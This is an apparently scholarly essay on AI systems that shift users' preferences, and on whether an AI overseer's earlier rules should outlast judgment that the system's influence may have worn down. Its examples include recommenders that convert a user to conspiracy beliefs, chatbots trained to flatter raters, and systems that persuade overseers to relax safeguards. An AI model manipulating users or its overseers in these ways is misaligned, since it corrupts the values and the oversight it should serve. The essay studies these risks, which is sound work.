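A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Whichever policy the AI follows in such a problem, at least one of the person's possible selves would have preferred another. If one policy is best by all of those standards, the AI can follow it without favoring one possible self over another.

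### Bob and the conspiracy content

At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook or leaves him with it. Unconverted Bob scores a step at −100 if the system shows him the content and 10 if it does nothing. Converted Bob scores showing the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including those at which Bob has the other outlook.

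These are the totals over ten steps if Bob starts unconverted:

| Policy | Scored by unconverted Bob | Scored by converted Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the content | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show it | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous, because unconverted Bob wants the system never to show him the content and converted Bob wants it always to.

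Scoring each step by Bob's current values can reward the system for converting him, though it may seem a fair compromise because he is the one living through that step. Bob scores the first piece of content at −100 and every later one at 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Over *H* steps, always showing him the content earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing earns 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but conversion scores higher over three, by 100 to 30, and its lead grows with every further step.

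The exact threshold depends on the scores. If converted Bob scored the content at 20 instead of 100, conversion would be the better policy only when the horizon exceeded twelve steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible outlooks and the change between them is predictable and irreversible. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon will bring the change about, whether it is good or bad for the person.

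Scoring every step by Bob's initial values gives his earlier self binding authority. If he starts unconverted, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy content, and would convert him again if he somehow stopped believing it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a small-scale version of the lock-in that people fear for whole societies, since it keeps one person's values as they were when developers measured them.

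Asking Bob again every few months might not release him, because while he is still converted he will say he wants more of the same. A therapy chatbot could trap someone less dramatically. If a user called Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot learns its goals from him then, it will encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

### The poet

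A system that serves someone's initial values can still have a reason to change them, though Bob's case might suggest otherwise. Carroll and colleagues show this by turning Parfit's recollection of wanting to be a poet into a planning problem. In it, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it.

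A system that scores every step by Derek's initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there. He will then score each step of his new life at −10, but the system doesn't count his current scores. Derek initially considers a life in poetry the best one available, but he can't live it without losing the values that led him to think so.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy stays the same no matter how severe the later misery is. Dworkin might reply that Derek's achievement as a poet matters more than how he feels about it. But Derek is competent throughout, so even Dworkin would let him change his mind and give up poetry.

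### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or ways of scoring what happens. They apply each to several examples, including Bob and Derek. The table groups the objectives by whose values count and gives the results if Bob starts unconverted and the horizon is longer than two steps:

| Whose values count | Objective | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
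| The initial self | Initial reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| The current self | Real-time reward | Converted | Left alone |
| The current self, looking one step ahead | Myopic reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| The final self | Final reward | Converted | Pushed into poetry until the last step |
| The self that would have developed without the AI | Natural shifts reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
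| The current self, provided the AI doesn't alter its development | Constrained real-time reward | Left alone | Left alone |
| A self the designers choose | Privileged reward | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| All selves, by agreement | ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone |

**The current self.** Carroll and colleagues use an abstract case to answer a possible defense of real-time scoring, that Bob's conversion is acceptable because he will enjoy the content more than being left alone. In their case, both of a person's outlooks agree. In her ordinary mood, she scores being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. Interference puts her in an elated mood, in which she scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and interference gets 20. In both moods she would rather the system never interfered.

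Real-time scoring nevertheless favors interfering at every step but the last, which earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185 over ten steps, compared with 50 for leaving her alone. Someone who cares only about enjoyment could accept this if the scores measure enjoyment on a common scale. But she opposes the interference in both moods, so the system would hardly be serving her preferences.

Another defense is that unconverted Bob should score the first piece of content much lower than −100 if it will lead to years as a conspiracy theorist. If the score were low enough, the system would not show him that content. But if unconverted Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, converted Bob may too. Each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's, and the totals would no longer measure how much either of them cares.

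A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to displease Bob now for the sake of his later enthusiasm. But it can still benefit from influence that works immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, and the system doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. With a longer horizon, however, a system might also learn that it benefits from making users addicted.

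It can also be hard to tell whether a system is shortsighted. Suppose a video site's recommender picks one video at a time, always choosing the one it predicts will be followed by the longest viewing session. If engineers keep retraining the recommender on what users do next, under idealized conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

**The final self.** People often understand an experience better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the final self judge. But a system that can change people can also choose which self judges it. Even with a horizon of one step, the system gets a reward of 100 for converting Bob, as judged by the conspiracy theorist he becomes, and only 10 for leaving him alone. In Derek's case, the best policy keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him, apparently because this brings back the ambitious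 Derek, who approves of those years.

Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Overseers usually rate a chatbot's answer after reading all of it, so training can reward flattery or a confident tone that wins them over as they read. The comparison is inexact, partly because it assumes that an overseer approaches each new answer in the same frame of mind. If one treats the whole answer as a single step, the method looks more like the myopic objective.

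An AI could serve the preferences a person would have developed without it. This approach avoids freezing Bob's values at the start, because they can still change as they would have anyway. But people can also develop badly on their own. If a lonely man would have drifted into extremism without the AI, the AI would serve the extremist's preferences. It would also push Derek into poetry, because his ambition would have lasted if the AI had left him alone.

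In the constrained version, the AI serves the current self but may not use any policy that changes how the person's outlook develops. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also prevent a tutor from getting a bored pupil interested in mathematics.

Both versions require designers to decide what counts as doing nothing, which can be difficult because some systems, such as news feeds, always have to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option in their example about misleading headlines, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

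Designers could treat one of a person's possible selves as the right judge. Dworkin's argument about dementia similarly gives authority to the competent self. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version in 2004, in which a system would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. These idealized people don't exist, so designers would have to guess what they would want.

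Even if the designers choose the right self as judge, that self's values may not survive. If they choose the ambitious Derek, for example, the system will still turn him into the Derek who hates poetry.

### Agreement among all selves

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective called ParetoUD to permit some influence without deciding which self is right. A policy passes if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing from every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve by one self's standards without making it worse by another's. Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges, in which the person must approve both before and after the nudge.

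Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and will stay undecided if the AI does nothing. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career, even though the two future selves disagree about which is better.

Inaction is the only policy that passes the test for Bob. Each time the system shows him conspiracy content, unconverted Bob's total falls by 110 points, so he can veto any policy that shows him even one piece. Converted Bob hates inaction just as much, but he can't veto it, because the test only rules out policies that do worse than inaction. If Bob's selves disagree about everything the system could do, it does nothing. This favors unconverted Bob only because he wants inaction.

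The test also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the system created them. Suppose a tutoring system could turn a pupil into someone who despises learning, though it does not plan to. That possible pupil would rate every lesson as worse than no lesson. The system is therefore not allowed to teach the actual pupil, who wants to learn.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test is very cautious, and suggest that if it permits no useful action, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. This is good advice for a system that would spread conspiracy theories, but it is less convincing for a therapy chatbot, since some patients reject help because of the condition the chatbot would treat.

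### Why the numbers can't identify the right judge

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energized and scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Once energized, she would even want the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

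Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, and the system's actions change her outlook in the same way. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases alike, so if it requires the trainer to nudge Diana, it also requires the other system to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues' argument requires only that the two cases could call for different treatment. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may reasonably want some peace.

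An obvious objection is that the model leaves out how each change came about. Conspiracy theories mislead Bob, while exercise doesn't mislead Diana, and a fuller description would include that difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers could gather everything relevant, especially from people's scores. A system on a social media site would have to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence on users' hobbies, travel plans, politics and much else.

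They also suggest letting people score changes in their own outlook, not just the steps themselves. Diana could then say, while tired, that she is glad to have a trainer who talks her into exercise. This would distinguish her from Bob if he said, before his conversion, that he never wanted anyone to convert him. But once converted, he might say he is glad someone did. Bob's earlier and later selves would then disagree about the conversion itself, and someone would still have to choose between them.

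Someone must first choose how to score a person's changing outlook. Engineers can then always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function and use standard methods to look for the best policy. In practice, the model helps designers see what a system would do under each scoring choice.

### Later work

Carroll and colleagues assume that developers already know every reward function a person could have. They argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because choosing between selves is hard even with perfect information. In practice, developers must also work out whether a person's different answers reflect different values.

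In a 2025 kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants gave different answers when they saw the same pair of patients again. The researchers ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or perhaps an average. They answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or the person had adopted new values.

Averaging is suitable when a participant's answers change at random. But suppose she used to count heavy drinking against a patient and now thinks it shouldn't matter. An average would count it half as much as before, which neither her earlier nor her later self thinks is right.

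Choices alone often don't reveal which kind of change has occurred. The participants who came to consider fewer facts, for example, may have worked out what mattered to them or become bored. AI models had error rates 5% to 16% higher for participants whose answers and apparent methods were both unstable than for stable participants, and their predictions for the unstable participants became less accurate over time.

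Such instability is a problem for Carroll and colleagues' model, in which any difference in scores can count as a different self. They would prefer not to count passing moods or tiredness as changes in a person's reward function, but they think current methods can't reliably separate these from preferences. Under ParetoUD, a bored participant could then veto a policy they would welcome when paying attention.

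Kanwal and Tran build on the model but criticize ParetoUD because they expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations. They consider influence on people's preferences natural and unavoidable, so they want to govern it. In their 2026 sketch of how to do this, they track a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, which they divide into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to her identity, and abstract values. The system would try to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within limits on how it may change her.

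One limit concerns conflict between these kinds of preference. If *D*ₜ measures how strongly they conflict at step *t*, a policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}D_t\leq\varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the final step, and ε is the most total conflict the designers will tolerate. The discount γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives less weight to later conflict. If someone's conflict measures 0.3 on each of ten days and γ is 1, the total is 3, so the policy fails if ε is 2. Another limit, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, concerns how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back at the end.

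Alice's assistant could satisfy both limits by soothing her worries about her health. At first her wish for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health, but the conflict fades as she stops worrying, and in the end she is content with what happened. Converted Bob would also endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore need their further requirements that changes in preference be based on knowledge and that the system not manipulate people. These would rule out an assistant that told Alice fast food was harmless. They would be harder to apply to one that told her nothing false but changed the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

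## How much authority an AI overseer's earlier judgments should have

When Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, she was deciding about her own health. An overseer's judgments mostly affect other people. The engineer who wrote that an AI system must never alter a customer's records without asking was deciding how a company would treat its customers. A year later he routinely approves changes made without asking, and the company has to decide how far to follow his original rule.

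No published work seems to apply the debate about precedent autonomy to people who oversee AI, so the comparison that follows extends arguments written about patients to these overseers.

### Why the medical argument doesn't transfer

Under Dworkin's integrity view, a woman can decide how others will treat her if she develops dementia, because people are entitled to shape their own lives. The engineer isn't shaping his own life when he decides what happens to customers' records. His integrity may entitle him to resign or to refuse to approve something he thinks is wrong, but not to have his standards enforced on strangers.

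Even if it did, Dworkin would side with the later engineer, because in his theory a competent person's change of mind replaces their earlier decision. The engineer would still pass any ordinary test of capacity, even if a year of contact with AI has made him care less about asking customers.

The company can doubt the engineer's present verdicts without questioning his competence. The law tests capacity in order to protect people's control over their own affairs, but the engineer reviews the system's work on behalf of others, so the company doesn't wrong him by doubting his verdicts. Similarly, a judge who has become close friends with a defendant can still decide where to live or whether to have an operation, but she shouldn't hear the defendant's case.

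His old rule may still deserve some authority if it is more likely to be right than his present view, if other people relied on it, or if he asked the company to hold him to it.

### When the earlier judgment is the better bet

Suppose an overseer answers the same yes-or-no question before and after a year of working with an AI system. In this invented example, his earlier judgment has a 70% chance of being right. His later judgment has a 90% chance if he has learned from the experience, but only a 40% chance if it has corrupted him. Errors in the two judgments are independent.

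Let *c* be the chance that he has been corrupted, as estimated before anyone compares his two answers. The chance that his later judgment is right is then

$$0.9(1-c)+0.4c=0.9-0.5c$$

If the two judgments disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the earlier one is right and the later one wrong is

$$0.7\times(0.1+0.5c)=0.07+0.35c$$

The chance that the later one is right and the earlier one wrong is

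$$0.3\times(0.9-0.5c)=0.27-0.15c$$

The first is larger than the second when 0.5*c* is more than 0.20, so the earlier judgment is more likely to be right in a disagreement once *c* exceeds 40%. It is right in 37% of disagreements if *c* is 20%, and in 61% if *c* is 60%.

More generally, if the earlier judgment is right with probability *e*, and the later one with probability *l* after learning and *k* after corruption, the threshold is

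$$c^{*}=\frac{l-e}{l-k}$$

Fairly small changes in the assumptions can move it a long way:

| Earlier judgment right | Later right if he learned | Later right if corrupted | Threshold for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| 70% | 90% | 60% | 67% |

The threshold doesn't depend on the assumption that the errors are independent. Cases where both judgments are right or both are wrong don't affect the comparison, so the judgment that is more accurate overall is always the better bet. Shared errors do affect how much better it is. Suppose *c* is 60% and the overseer's lifelong blind spots make his two judgments fail together so often that they disagree in only 20% of cases. The earlier judgment is then right in 75% of disagreements, compared with 61% if the errors were independent.

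The 40% threshold applies to someone's suspicion of corruption before they find that the two judgments disagree. Disagreement is a sign of corruption, since the judgments would disagree 54% of the time if he had been corrupted and 34% of the time if he had learned. Someone who starts with a 40% suspicion should therefore raise it to about 51% on finding that the judgments disagree. Comparing the raised figure with the threshold would count the disagreement twice.

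### How likely corruption is

No experiment on contact with AI gives a value for *c*. Some AI safety researchers expect the risk to be considerable even when a system is trying to help. They compare people to machine-learning systems, which often do well on the kind of data they learned from and badly on anything else. People's values also developed under a limited range of conditions, and AI may present an overseer with choices and arguments far outside that range. If the engineer asks for the best argument for relaxing his rule, the system may give him a mistaken one that he cannot resist.

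The risk is greater if someone is deliberately trying to change the engineer's mind. A manipulator can easily measure success, for example by counting how many more actions the engineer approves. Developers building a system to protect him have a harder task, because they must first distinguish manipulation from useful information. Keeping him away from all outside arguments would avoid the problem, but it would also prevent him from learning.

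However, people can sometimes catch their own mistakes. An overseer may feel uneasy about an argument he can't refute, or correct a hasty reaction by thinking it over. These checks probably work better against the occasional bad argument than against a system that has had a year to learn what convinces him.

The comparison with machine learning also counts against the earlier judgment, because the engineer wrote his rule with even less experience of what the system might do. Suppose his earlier judgments are right 90% of the time on familiar questions but only 50% of the time on new kinds of question, while the chances for his later judgments are the same on both. On familiar questions, the earlier judgment is then more likely to be right if there is any chance that the later one is corrupted. On new ones, it is more likely to be right only if that chance exceeds 80%. The company should therefore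 trust his old view more on whether to read customers' private messages than on how the system should negotiate with another company's AI.

### What counts as the right answer

The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer. That is reasonable if the engineer is judging whether a change will cause billing errors, but less clearly so if he is judging whether customers deserve to be asked. Pettigrew, who thinks values are subjective, would deny that either of the engineer's selves is more accurate about what customers deserve.

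One reply is that the right answer is the one the engineer would give if he knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky (2004) wanted an AI to apply this idea to all of humanity. He illustrates it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

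A person's volitions can be close to what they think now or far from it. Fred would agree at once to take box B if someone told him about the diamond. Other volitions would become obvious to him only after long education and argument, and his present self could never understand some of them.

This suggests asking whether the engineer, before he started the job, would have accepted his later view if someone had explained it. If he now approves changes to records because customers have started ticking a box that permits them, his earlier self would presumably have accepted that, so his two selves don't disagree about values. But if he would have needed months of working with the system to see the point, we can't tell whether he would have learned something in that time or been worn down. Yudkowsky warns people who are helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to,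 because we are bad at predicting what others would come to accept and too eager to interfere for their own good. We should be similarly suspicious of a manager who claims to know what the engineer would have thought after ten years of reflection.

Philosophers who define what is good for a person as what an idealized version of her would value have a related difficulty, because they must say which process of idealization counts. Even giving the engineer all the relevant information may not be neutral, since the arguments he met first might affect how he responded to the rest. A process that includes a year with the AI system will probably produce someone like the later engineer, while one that leaves that year out may produce someone closer to the earlier engineer. Each will approve of the process that produced him.

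Idealization can be useful even if it has no single correct version. If the engineer would reach the same verdict by many different routes, some involving AI and some not, that is good evidence that the verdict fits what he cares about. If the routes lead to different verdicts, someone has to decide which to trust, and the idea of an ideal self doesn't settle that.

### When other people relied on the earlier judgment

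Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draft instructions for patients going home. It appoints a nurse, Farida, to approve the drafts, and publishes the standards she has written. One standard requires every draft to warn patients about drugs that are dangerous with alcohol. Because of these standards, a patients' group drops its opposition to the system. A year later, Farida has come to think the warnings clutter the page, and she approves drafts without them.

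The patients' group has a legitimate complaint even if Farida is right about the clutter. It accepted the system on a condition, and she dropped the condition without telling anyone. An earlier judgment can therefore be binding, at least for a time, because others relied on it, whether or not it was more accurate than the later one.

But this authority belongs to the patients' group, so the group can release Farida from her old standard. Her case is easier than Pyotr's because the hospital can ask the group, whereas nobody can ask the young Pyotr whether Anna may break her promise to him. If the group agrees to shorter instructions, Farida's old standard no longer has authority on this ground.

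It also matters what people were relying on. They may have trusted Farida's judgment in general, including her ability to learn, as patients expect their doctor to keep up with medicine. Holding her to her first opinions would then disappoint them. The hospital could prevent misunderstandings by announcing at the start which standards she may revise alone and which she may revise only after consulting others.

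Many people affected by a system have never heard of its overseers and haven't relied on their standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards themselves. If those people agree to the standards, their agreement gives the standards authority, so it doesn't matter much which overseer first wrote them down or whether she still believes in them.

### When the overseer asked to be held to it

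The engineer may have added a sentence to his rule: "If I start approving these changes, don't listen to me." This is a Ulysses contract, but his case differs from that of P, the electrician who asks in advance to be treated early when he becomes manic. P's episodes end, and his doctors have evidence of illness besides their disagreement with him. The engineer's contact with the system lasts as long as his job, and it may be hard to tell whether he has drifted or learned. In that respect he is more like Waldron's Bridget, whose friend should return the key to her library although she once asked him not to.

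Unlike Bridget's friend, the company can reply that it isn't restricting what the engineer may read or how he may live. He can argue against his old rule, and he can resign. Many organizations require two signatures on large payments, and an accountant who thinks this is fussy must still get the second signature. The company could fairly make the engineer's old rule a condition of the job even if he had never asked for it, so his request adds less authority than it first appears to.

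The request is more useful for showing what he feared. If he feared becoming tired or too trusting, his request covers a gradual loss of interest in asking customers, but it doesn't obviously cover a change of mind after a survey in which customers said the questions annoyed them.

A request to be bound can also come from the self with worse judgment. Suppose the engineer, after a year with the system, is about to take three months' leave and signs a statement telling the company to ignore any doubts he has when he comes back. If a request were enough, the company would have to hold him, when he is rested and more independent, to opinions he formed under the system's influence. Most of us would ignore the statement because we trust him less when he signs it than when he returns. So a request to be bound has force mainly when we already have reason to think the self who made it was the better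 judge.

### Degrees of authority

One night, the system proposes to merge 40,000 customer records that it has identified as duplicates and then delete the originals. Asking every customer would take weeks. The engineer would approve the merge, but his old rule forbids it. The company could give the rule anything from slight influence to complete control:

| Authority of the old rule | What the company does | Main weakness |
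|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | Weighs the rule against his present view | A confident present view can easily outweigh it |
| Trigger for review | Sends the case to someone else | Many false alarms |
| Default until he justifies the change to unexposed people | Waits until he has convinced them | Some good reasons are hard to convey |
| Veto on irreversible steps | Merges the records but keeps the originals | Waiting can also do permanent harm |
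| Full binding force | Refuses the merge until it has asked every customer | Nobody can correct a bad rule |

If the rule is one piece of evidence, the decision depends on how likely corruption seems. On the figures in the calculation, the company should go ahead if it estimates the chance of corruption at 20% and refuse if it estimates 60%. Someone other than the engineer should weigh the evidence, because his present view is part of that evidence and would count twice if it also influenced the weighing.

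By reviewing the cases where the engineer's old and new verdicts differ, the company avoids choosing between his two selves, but often the difference will mean nothing. If verdicts varied as much as they did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, a company that compared old and new verdicts on 1,000 cases might send 60 to 200 of them for review even if nobody's values had shifted. Reversals aren't necessarily a sign of carelessness either, since participants who took more facts about the patients into account tended to be less consistent. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out to some of these people where their answers conflict. That would be an easy first step for the company, and the engineer may realize that he had no particular reason for one of his verdicts.

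If the rule is a default, the person who wants to abandon it has to justify doing so, much as the recipient of a suspicious gift has to justify it under the law of undue influence. The engineer might do this by explaining to three colleagues who have never worked with the system that duplicate records cause wrong bills, and showing them that earlier merges went well. They need to be able to follow his reasons and check his facts, but they need not share his enthusiasm. If he can only tell them that they would understand after a year in his job, the rule still applies.

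This will sometimes block a real insight, because experience can teach things that are hard to put into words. The engineer may also bring arguments that the system wrote for him, with more factual claims than his colleagues can check on the spot, so his colleagues should get a short written case and enough time to check it. Eventually, companies may struggle to find anyone who has had little contact with AI, and may have to settle for people who haven't worked with the particular system under review.

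A veto on irreversible steps is the easiest of the stronger options to defend. Suppose that wrongly deleting the original records would be three times as bad as wrongly keeping them, and that deletion was as likely to be right as wrong before anyone judged it. The company should then follow the old refusal if

$$3(0.07+0.35c)>0.27-0.15c$$

This holds whenever *c* is above 5%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, *c* would have to be above 40%. If the old rule had allowed deletion and the present engineer objected to it, then on the same figures the company should follow the old rule only if *c* was above about 93%. So the unequal stakes favor whichever self wants to stop, whether earlier or later.

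Yudkowsky originally proposed a similar asymmetry for his AI, which would need less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. He soon dropped this from the rules the AI would have to start with, fearing it would create too much inertia and make large improvements too difficult. Inertia would also be a problem for the company. If duplicate records lead it to cut off a family's electricity in winter, waiting may do irreversible damage. A veto that applies only to actions won't prevent such harm. It may also fail to stop a long series of reversible steps that together leave the company unable to manage without the system.

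If the earlier judgment were fully binding, the company would have to ask every customer before the merge, even if the engineer had written the rule only because of a software fault that no longer exists. The case for the earlier judgment doesn't support this, because better evidence can outweigh the judgment's reliability, the people who relied on it can release him from it, and his request doesn't cover changes he had no reason to fear. Yudkowsky criticizes plans to give an AI a fixed list of moral principles because they include no way to recover if the principles turn out to be wrong, and a rule that nobody may revise has the same problem.

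For routine, reversible decisions, it is probably enough to treat the old rule as evidence and hold a review if the conflict persists. Treating the rule as a default is more appropriate when the public accepted the system because of it, or when the company has a definite reason to suspect the system's influence. The veto makes sense for steps like deletion, even when that suspicion is slight.

### Locking in ignorance

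The most obvious objection to giving old judgments authority is that they preserve the overseer's earlier ignorance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this danger. In the model, a society's conditions determine which values would serve a person best. As those conditions change, the person gradually adapts, but his AI assistant keeps a record of his past values and pulls him back toward them.

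Suppose that the best values move at a constant speed *v*, and leave out chance and the influence of other people. The equations that Tomašev and colleagues use then imply that the person settles at a fixed distance behind the best values:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here *w* is how quickly he learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls him, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1, the gap is 0.1 without pull from the assistant. With α at 0.2, the gap is 0.14 if the assistant updates its record quickly (λ = 0.5) and 0.5 if it updates slowly (λ = 0.05). If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing.

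Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches the values they hold. A person and his assistant can therefore keep agreeing while both fall further behind. The same might happen with an overseer and an AI system, in which case a high approval rate would not be reassuring.

This is a good argument against enforcing the engineer's rule forever, but a weaker one against giving it any authority. In the model, social conditions determine which values are best, so keeping up with them is always good. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical prescriptions and that resisting some social changes can be morally necessary. Their assistant also pulls people toward their own past, while the worry about the engineer is that the system pulls him toward its own way of working. The model can illustrate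 the harm an outdated record can do, but it can't show whether the engineer's new view is an improvement.

Following the later judgment can cause lock-in too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) observes that language models learn what people believe, repeat it back to them, and then learn from them again. It hypothesizes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift, because the loop makes people more confident and they come to trust AI. It is unclear how far people's willingness to explore new ideas would counteract the loop. But the engineer's company could create a small version of the loop by training each new system on his latest approvals. His old rule would then be one of the few standards the loop had not affected. The company can guard against both kinds of lock-in by keeping the rule on record and letting people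 argue for changing it.

### Losing moral progress

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have "a veto over the future". He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Many would have been horrified to learn that federal law had ended slavery everywhere, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If their judgment had been binding, they would have prevented some of the clearest moral improvements in the country's history.

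He considers a safeguard in which a "Last Judge", chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, looks at what an AI is going to do and answers only yes or no. But he expects that something about the future would horrify people today however well things went, so a judge's horror would be poor evidence that anything was wrong.

An overseer's old judgment is usually a year or two old, so any one decision puts much less moral progress at stake. Argument can also override a default. Reformers have often had to persuade people who at first disagreed with them, and the engineer's unexposed colleagues would have to listen to his reasons.

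But persuasion takes time, and the old standard keeps harming people in the meantime. Suppose Farida has learned from a year of drafts that the system gives worse instructions to patients who speak little English, and she wants a translator to check those instructions. Making those patients wait while she convinces a committee would be perverse. The hospital could let changes that add a safeguard take effect at once and require justification only for those that remove one. This wouldn't resolve every case, because a safeguard for one group can burden another. If the translator's checks kept other patients in hospital overnight, someone would have to compare the two harms.

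### Earlier values had causes too

Outside influences also shaped the engineer's original caution. Perhaps his parents taught him to respect other people's property, or his last employer lost a lawsuit over altered records. As Sergeant points out, people don't choose most of their values. It may therefore seem arbitrary to treat influences from before he met the AI system as part of his own judgment and later ones as corruption.

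The reply is that an unexposed judgment only needs to be independent of the system it will help to supervise, not free from all influence. An auditor who grew up poor and hates waste can still check a company's accounts properly, but not if the company has been paying for his holidays. His childhood may have biased him, but nobody arranged it to make him approve these accounts. Training, by contrast, can adjust an AI system toward whatever wins the engineer's approval.

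This reply has limits. Many overseers may have used other chatbots for years before recording their first judgment, possibly chatbots from the developer whose new system they will supervise. Their judgments would then be only partly independent. Overseers from similar backgrounds may also share prejudices unrelated to AI, which independence from the system does not correct. In the worked example, if such prejudices reduced the accuracy of the earlier judgment from 70% to 60% and left the later one unchanged, the chance of corruption would have to exceed 60% before the earlier judgment became more reliable.
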